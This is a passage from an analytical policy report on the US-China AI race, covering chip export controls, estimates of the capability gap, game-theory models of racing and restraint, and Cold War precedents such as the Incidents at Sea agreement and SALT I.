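Enforcement has been patchy. According to the Indian newspaper Dainik Jagran, The Washington Post found banned Blackwell B300 chips openly on sale in Shenzhen in November 2026. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so it can be hard to tell a permitted service from a smuggling route. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

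China is also making more of its own AI chips. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic chips will take 50 percent of the Chinese market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Because that is a share of sales, keeping foreign chips out raises it even if Chinese factories produce no more chips, so China could reach 50 percent and still be short of compute.

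### DeepSeek and the capability gap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. Trump called it a "wake-up call". Many Americans had thought China was well behind, and R1 made the export controls look like a failure.

The evidence from R1 was weaker than it first looked. R1 was a poor test of the tighter rules because DeepSeek had trained its underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China before October 2023. OpenAI had also already announced o3, a stronger model. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, note that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation (training a model on another model's output) but published no evidence. If the accusation was true, DeepSeek's success depended partly on American models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought R1 was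 about what one would expect from a competitor catching up over time, and argued for tighter chip controls.

Most estimates of the gap since then compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of how far China is behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability with an index of many benchmarks, and it estimated the gap in cybersecurity separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested cybersecurity alone in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

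| Estimate | Models compared | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models open to the public | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
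| AISI, July 2026 | China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and earlier closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

Three months may understate how far the Chinese models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The cybersecurity figures are probably more relevant to military planners, since hacking is one of the abilities that each government fears in the other's models. But the cybersecurity gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

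All these figures leave out models that American companies have built but not released. They also don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run at once. A shortage of chips could severely limit how many China can run, even if its best model were as good as any American one.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the gap between American and Chinese models cannot show how well the controls work. According to 4o4-ai's summary, *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found it "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had. If compute mattered as much as supporters of the controls assume, the gap should have widened. One possible explanation is that the controls had a delayed effect, because Chinese developers could still use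 H800s they had bought before the rules tightened and, until November 2026, could rent newer chips abroad. Lambert also argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Developers need revenue to pay for more compute, and Chinese developers might run short of money as well as chips.

### Would a secure lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of the controls usually defend them as a way to stay ahead. In *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), Chris McGuire, who once worked for the 2021 commission, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were "critical" to American leadership. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared selling China the best AI chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI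 Export Controls Against China* (2026).

A lead could also allow time for safety. A government whose companies are six months ahead can delay a dangerous model for three months and still be ahead when the delay ends. Even a three-month lead would be several times as long as the June 2026 ban on two Anthropic models.

The argument assumes that the leader will use the extra time for safety. An American company can be far ahead of its Chinese rivals but only weeks ahead of an American one, so it may feel unable to stop unless the government makes its American rivals stop too. The stated goal of the controls is also a problem, because if the United States wants the largest possible lead, every month it spends on safety counts as a loss. And a lead of a few months would be little use if making advanced AI safe took years.

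Goldstein and Salib think a large lead makes cooperation less likely. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the start, has good reason to run. But two runners at the starting line would do better to call the race off. They argue that the United States and China should likewise be most willing to stop when they are level, because each then faces a serious risk of losing.

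They extend this to a race with "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the one before, perhaps because AI speeds up the development of better AI. In such a race the leader gains the most from going faster. When two countries are level, each gains little from a small extra effort because the other can match it. If this is right, the controls make it safer for the United States to hold back, but they also give it more reason to go faster.

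But a close race can also tempt either side to race in secret, because if small leads grow into large ones, a secret burst of effort could decide the outcome. Each government would therefore want strong evidence that the other had stopped. Goldstein and Salib recognise this fear and propose a joint American-Chinese frontier laboratory and mutual transparency. They also doubted that China had caught up in 2025, and according to estimates from 2026, it still hasn't. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning against widening the gap than as a reason to expect the United States to stop now.

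### Are chips useful in a bargain?

Because China needs advanced chips, the United States might offer to sell them in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. Beijing's reaction to the remote-access rule suggests it still cares about access. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

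So far Washington has not offered China chips in exchange for more caution in developing AI. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, he asked for money for the US government in return. The 2022 rule based licences on the risk that buyers would use the chips against American interests. China could not get more chips by testing its frontier models more carefully or delaying the next one, so the controls gave it no reason to do either.

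The frequent reversals also make American offers harder to rely on. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told reporters that Beijing was being patient while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do".

China can also withhold supplies. In December 2024 it responded to wider chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these minerals for chips and military equipment, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The Straits Times reports that Chinese export controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China suspended the minerals ban under a truce in November 2025, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension despite the new American rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing could still re-escalate.

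The American government has been cautious too. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Each side's ability to hurt the other has therefore led to some restraint over trade. It hasn't slowed AI development on either side, and it makes American officials less willing to enforce the controls that are supposed to give them leverage.

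### Containment and self-sufficiency

Critics think the controls have confirmed Chinese fears that the United States wants to keep China weak. In March 2023, five months after the first rule took effect, China's State Council (its cabinet) cited external "containment" as a reason to become self-reliant in technology faster. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Such statements serve a diplomatic purpose, but Chinese officials had little need to exaggerate, since Kendler had announced that the goal was the largest possible lead.

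It is less clear how much the controls sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing had planned for greater technological independence since 2006, and in 2015 it set a target for domestic companies to supply 40 percent of the chips in mobile phones sold in China. CSIS found that China's capacity to make older kinds of chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. The 2022 controls targeted newer chips and began late in that period, so they cannot explain most of the growth.

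The controls probably had more effect on Chinese customers. A company that could count on buying Nvidia's chips had little reason to accept worse ones from a local supplier. Once Washington could cut off its supply at any time, the company had a reason to order some chips at home, and those orders would help Chinese chipmakers improve. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers of older chips are already switching to domestic suppliers, partly to protect themselves against future controls.

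Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). There is also a strategic argument for his position, besides the commercial one. If China runs its AI on American chips, the United States can use the supply to reward or punish it, so China has something to lose by breaking an agreement. The United States loses that leverage if China makes its own chips.

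Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s is a problem for both camps. It suggests that selling chips will not restore China's dependence, at least while Chinese leaders expect another cutoff. It also means that offering H200s would win few concessions from the Chinese government, even though several large internet companies have obtained about 10,000 each and face growing demand for compute. Blackwell chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines would probably win more, because Chinese substitutes for them are further away, but that may change. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment as China appeared to be making breakthroughs, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). If China learns to make such machines itself, an American offer to sell them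 will do very little to persuade it to show restraint.

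## What game theory says about a two-country race

Whether a government can safely match a rival's restraint depends on what it would gain by racing, how dangerous a race would be, and how soon it would learn that the rival had cheated. Game theorists study such choices by giving each side a payoff for every outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for that side. The example that follows illustrates what a government would have to believe before holding back made sense. Its payoffs are invented, so it can't establish which game Washington and Beijing are really playing.

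### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains an advantage. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
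| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). China faces the same payoffs. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for both countries, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

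### Repeating the game

Governments can revise their choices, so a country that cheats this year may face a rival that races next year. Suppose each side holds back until it finds the other racing, then races for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it deters cheating depends partly on how much a government cares about the future, which is usually measured by a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.8, a payoff in the next period is worth 80 percent of the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away is worth 64 percent.

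Suppose also that the other side discovers cheating only after k periods. A government that cheats gets 4 in each of those periods and 1 in every period after that, while one that keeps its word gets 3 throughout. After discounting, cheating is worth a steady payoff of 4 − 3δ^k. Restraint holds if this is no more than 3, so δ^k must be at least 1/3.

With δ at 0.8, restraint survives a four-period delay in detecting cheating, when δ^k is about 0.41, but not a five-period delay, when it is 0.328. A more patient government, with δ at 0.9, could tolerate a delay of ten periods, while one with δ at 0.5 could tolerate only one. Detecting cheating sooner can therefore make up for a good deal of impatience.

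The threat of future racing has to remain credible, however. If both sides know which round will be the last, both race in that round because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will race in the last round regardless, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A decisive lead has a similar effect. If the cheating country is too far ahead to catch by the time it is discovered, it keeps its payoff of 4 permanently, which beats the 3 from restraint however patient the country is. If cheating produces such a lead only with probability w, restraint holds when (1 − w)δ^k is at least 1/3. With δ at 0.8 and a delay k of three periods, restraint fails once w rises above about 35 percent.

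The economist Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, built a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) around this problem. In the repeated version of the game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI.

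Suppose that, if AGI arrived in the current round, a country that raced alone would gain one unit more than if it had held back. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, ordinary returns from careful development need to exceed those from racing by only about 0.11 to keep both sides from racing. At 50 percent, the difference has to be one unit. A government that thinks the breakthrough is close therefore has less reason to care about later rounds. The RAND model may understate this effect because it keeps the chance of arrival fixed whatever the two countries do. If racing brings AGI sooner, it also leaves less time to punish the country that raced.

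### Adding a chance of disaster

The game changes if a race is dangerous even to the winner. Suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves each side with −6 instead of its usual payoff. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2. The same calculation gives the other new payoffs.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2 |
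| United States races | 2, −1.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

An official who expects China to hold back now compares 3 for restraint with 2 for racing, and chooses restraint. An official who expects China to race compares −1.2 for holding back with −0.4 for racing, and still races, because holding back would leave the country behind and exposed to the same disaster. This is an assurance game. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the risk of disaster, q, passes 10 percent.

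The remaining obstacle is doubt about the rival. If an American official thinks China will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − 1.2(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − 0.4(1 − p). Restraint is worth more when p is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so it can be the better choice even if the official thinks China is slightly more likely to race than to hold back. This threshold depends heavily on the risk.

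| Risk that a race ends in disaster | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | Certainty |
| 15 percent | 63 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 percent |
| 30 percent | 26 percent |

So far the risk has been the same whether one country races or both do, but two racers may well cut more corners than one. If the risk stays at 20 percent for a lone racer but is r in a mutual race, joining a race that the rival has already begun is worth 1 − 7r, while staying out is worth −1.2. Staying out is better once r exceeds about 0.31. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither government needs to check on the other.

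Few governments are likely to see their own position this way. To do so, American officials would have to believe that joining the race would raise the danger by more than half. If they think American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, they may instead believe that an American victory is the safest outcome.

### Did the commission have the right game?

These payoffs offer a way to test the 2021 commission's case for its unverifiable pledge on nuclear launches. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* presents the pledge as an answer to "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

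In a prisoner's dilemma, the pledge would achieve nothing. If nobody can ever detect cheating, k has no limit, and δ^k falls below 1/3 however patient the governments are. Each side would do better by signing and then automating its launch system.

The commission reasons that a government has less incentive to automate when it is confident that its rival will show restraint. This holds only in an assurance game. With the payoffs above, a pledge would change a government's decision if it raised that confidence from 40 to 50 percent, but not if it raised it from 10 to 30 percent.

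Even in an assurance game, a government that secretly intended to automate would want its rivals to hold back, just as a racer in the example gets 2 if the other side holds back and −0.4 if it doesn't. Such a government would gladly sign, so others would learn little about its plans from its signature. The commission's proposed campaign against countries that refused might win more signatures, but each would be less informative because insincere governments would have another reason to sign.

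The commission's term "prisoner's dilemma" does fit the case in its endnote, because a leader who trusts machines more than officers has a reason to automate regardless of what other countries do. An unverifiable pledge is therefore most useful when countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model assumes that several teams are competing to build the first transformative AI, and it predicts how careful they would be. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

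A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. If μ is 2, so that differences in capability can outweigh any speed gained by neglecting safety, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

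| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

In this model, enmity and extra competitors make a race more dangerous, as expected, but the effect of information is more surprising. A team that doesn't know its own strength or its rivals' gains little from taking risks. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins, because it can only do so when every other team is weak too. When all the teams know each other's strength, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. With two teams, a close race is more common than a race between two weak teams, at least when μ is large.

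These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and how much it helps depends on a quantity called decisiveness, m. If two states are equally capable and one puts 0.1 less into safety, that state's chance of winning is about 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50. States are tempted to cut corners on safety only when a small advantage is likely to settle the race, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

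Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that openness can make a race safer. A state that learns it is far ahead can be careful, and one that learns it is far behind may stop trying so hard, but a state that learns it is level with its rival will cut safety to get ahead. In an example with high enmity, complete openness is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that.

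The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a buildup, but it is weaker evidence for the model, which concerns how carefully states develop a new technology, not how many weapons they make.

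The development of the atomic bomb fits more closely. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Once success looked likely, the Americans began to conceal their work. They went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

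In another version of the model, the loser also runs dangerous tests. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own care removes only part of the danger. If the two contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, investment in safety can fall by as much as 45 percent when neither knows its capability. This version seems closer to AI, since American and Chinese companies keep training and testing powerful models whoever is ahead.

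It is therefore unclear whether more openness would help the United States and China. Most estimates put the gap between their released models at only a few months, which looks like the kind of close race in which openness does harm. But nobody knows how decisive a few months would be, and Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. The two governments could study the same test results and disagree about who was ahead.

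Learning how capable a rival is differs from learning whether it is holding back. Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models cover only the first, because their racers cannot agree to stop. This helps explain why they seem to conflict with Goldstein and Salib, who argued that two countries should be most willing to call off a race when they are evenly matched. Evenly matched rivals may have the most to gain from an agreement and still be the most reckless if they fail to reach one.

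### When restraint serves each side's interest

When governments can choose whether to race, their choice depends on whether the prize outweighs the danger. In the one-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first. If either accelerates, the danger lowers each country's payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less than c.

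Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. That gain is worth 2, a quarter of the difference between coming first and coming second. If the expected harm from acceleration is more than 2, each side prefers restraint provided the other is restrained. This suggests that, besides warning about disaster, governments could make restraint easier by sharing the benefits, so that coming second is worth more, or by making a country that rushes less likely to win.

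In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if winning the race would bring as large an advantage as advocates of racing believe, then racing must also be very dangerous. They start from the advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival.

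If so, a rival would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the project's data centres before it was finished. Secrecy would not easily solve this, because the rival will keep up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think losing control is more likely under the advocates' assumptions, because a decisive lead would require progress too fast for control methods to keep up. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would be powerful enough to overthrow their own government.

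Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The other two entries in their payoff table seem to be swapped, because as printed a state does better by holding back even when its rival races, which contradicts the text. If the entries are switched, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a government that sees more than about an 11 percent chance of its rival doing the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even very imperfect verification could be enough.

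In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If American officials consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will go ahead, because they would hold back only if they were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. Like the first example, this is an assurance game, but it requires a great deal of trust rather than very little.

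The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is strong against people who expect superintelligence to bring total military dominance, but weaker against planners who expect AI to bring only a large advantage. Such planners might see a valuable prize, a moderate risk and little danger that China would go to war over it, a situation that could easily be a prisoner's dilemma. Faster drones and better cyberweapons would probably bring this kind of limited advantage.

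#### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a disaster would have to be for a pause on superintelligence to suit both sides. In their model, each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows the state down. They based the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

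The central quantity is C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched rivals, the formulas give these minimum values of C.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
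| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, states race if they think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does, and above 8.9 each would pause alone. More uncertainty makes both kinds of pause easier, because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome. A smaller prize also makes them easier.

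If the conditions of the first row hold but one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than a rival gains by racing while the leader pauses, the two states will pause at different values of C. The leader will pause whatever the other does once C passes about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard will not pause until C reaches about 3.6. If C were 2, two level rivals could settle on a mutual pause, but in this unequal race the leader would pause and the laggard would keep racing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". This result counts against the hope that a large American lead, protected by chip controls, would make restraint easier for both countries.

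At least one model predicts a cautious laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states use risky technologies, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use such a technology unless it catches up. A leader might also offer the other side something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions, each side does better by keeping the pact, so it needs no outside enforcement. Washington has shown little interest in such a trade and has instead sold China advanced chips for money.

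Roussel and colleagues call their pause a moratorium, but when both states in the model pause, one of them still safely builds superintelligence and collects the winner's payoff. Their result therefore supports a slow, careful race better than it supports stopping. A halt in which no one received that payoff would need a separate calculation, and the answer would depend on how much each government valued the status quo.

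They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Xi's warnings and the Qiushi essay of 2026 fit this trend, but Trump has dismissed the industry's concerns as "a hoax", and both governments would have to agree to a pause.

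### What the models leave out

#### States are not single actors

All these models treat a country or a team as one person with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American party competing in elections every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. In the repeated game, this preference means a low δ. A president who valued each period at half the one before could be relied on to cooperate only if the other side discovered cheating within a single period, although the country as a whole might be far more patient.

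Leaders may also disagree with their citizens about which outcomes are bad. Katzke and Futerman count an extreme concentration of power as a cost of winning, and for most Americans it would be, but an official or chief executive who expected to hold that power might count it as a benefit. Chinese leaders already rule without competitive elections, so they would not worry about losing a liberal democracy, though they might fear a rival faction gaining control of the system.

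A government that promised restraint would also have to impose it on its own companies. A company that won the race would keep most of the profit, while the whole world would share the harm from a disaster. The race between companies could therefore remain a prisoner's dilemma even if the two governments were in an assurance game.

#### The two sides may disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and dangers in the same way, and list this among the limitations of their model. This assumption can determine whether the countries race. In the earlier example with a disaster payoff of −6, suppose that Chinese officials put the risk at 20 percent while American officials put it at 5 percent. For the Americans, racing alone is worth 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing is also better if China races, so they will race whatever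 China does. The Chinese would prefer mutual restraint, but they will race too if they understand how the Americans see the risk.

So one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Inspections would not prevent it, because the sceptic is racing to win the prize rather than out of fear that the other country will cheat. Evidence about the danger might prevent it. If experiments or accidents persuaded the American officials in this example that the risk was above 10 percent, they would begin to prefer mutual restraint.

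The disagreement can also occur within a single government. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders interpret uncertainty differently, and that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. The models leave out this kind of mistake because their players always know which game they are in.

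#### The payoffs are guesses

Nobody can measure how much a government values winning or how bad it thinks a disaster would be, so the payoffs are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the conclusion. With a 20 percent risk of disaster, raising the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 5 increases how confident a country must be that the other will hold back, from 44 to 80 percent, before it does the same. Raising the payoff to 6 restores the prisoner's dilemma.

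*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to get around this by finding which guesses matter most. In its model, doing nothing is worth zero, and the level of risk at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game depends only on the ratio between the value of winning and the cost of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes when the risk reaches 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the game changes at 1 percent. How much a country would suffer by losing does not affect this threshold, but a country that would suffer more needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

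This argument for restraint depends on how bad the decision-makers think disaster would be compared with how good victory would be. It looks robust because human extinction seems far more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But a commenter on the post observed that a leader might expect superintelligence to cure ageing, and so place an enormous value on winning. Other leaders may not believe in the disaster at all.

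Repeating the game offers some protection against bad guesses. If racing alone is worth 6, twice as much as mutual restraint, and the discount factor δ is 0.8, restraint still holds as long as each side discovers cheating within two periods and neither can gain a decisive lead in that time. This calculation leaves out the risk of disaster.

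## Cold War agreements between rivals

When rivals face the same choice repeatedly, restraint lasts only while each side can catch the other cheating soon enough to respond. In the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on naval encounters, missiles and biological weapons, and cheating was much easier to detect under some of them than others. Ships' crews could see whether the other navy was keeping the rules, and satellites could count missile silos, but nobody could check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The Americans also shared a way of locking nuclear weapons, without asking for any promise in return.

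### Rules for ships that meet at sea

American and Soviet forces often harassed each other at sea in the 1960s. Pedrozo (2012) lists low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping of ships and mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies then needed only two short rounds of talks to settle the text of an agreement.

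In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972, the US and Soviet navies each promised to keep clear of the other's formations and to keep their surveillance ships at a safe distance. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*, quotes a ban on "aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes" at the other side. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build. The United States insisted on excluding encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, which the US Navy still opposed in 2017, the U.S. Naval Institute reported.

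The American and Soviet navies met every year to discuss each other's complaints. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight incidents in just over two weeks around the USS Harlan County, a ship they had sent to watch Soviet exercises. Some officials wanted to postpone that year's review, but a legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow and skipped only the lavish social events, according to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Three years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when his side raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". After a Soviet complaint, American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

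The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Pedrozo thinks the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe manoeuvres for forty years, which is hard to reconcile with the events of April 1980. These judgments come mostly from people close to the US Navy, and better relations in the early 1970s probably explain some of the drop. An episode from September 1983 is stronger evidence that the agreement helped, because relations were very bad at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and their navy was interfering with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped.

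The U.S. and Russian navies still held their annual meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). By then Russian jets had made several dangerous passes, including one within 50 feet of an American patrol plane in 2017.

The agreement probably lasted because neither navy gave up anything it needed to win a war. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, find that modest agreements to give notice of missile launches have also lasted, even though the United States and Russia are now without arms control for the first time since 1972. The 2021 commission's proposed incidents agreement for autonomous systems would likewise not require either side to give up anything it needs to win a war.

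### Missile limits that satellites could check

The day after the naval agreement, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later cut to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A good defence gives a rival a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it, so limiting defences removed one cause of the buildup.

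Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. An American proposal for a missile freeze had failed in 1964 partly because it would have needed inspectors on the ground. The Soviets refused them, and American officials privately doubted that they wanted Soviet inspectors either. Better satellites removed the need for inspectors, but they could photograph only the silos and not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising.

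The United States and the Soviet Union could sign the ABM Treaty out of self-interest. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons for limiting arms, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the treaty.

The treaty's hardest test came in 1983, when American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports this. The United States complained loudly,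 but it stayed in the treaty and did little else for six years. It could wait because one unfinished radar barely changed the military balance.

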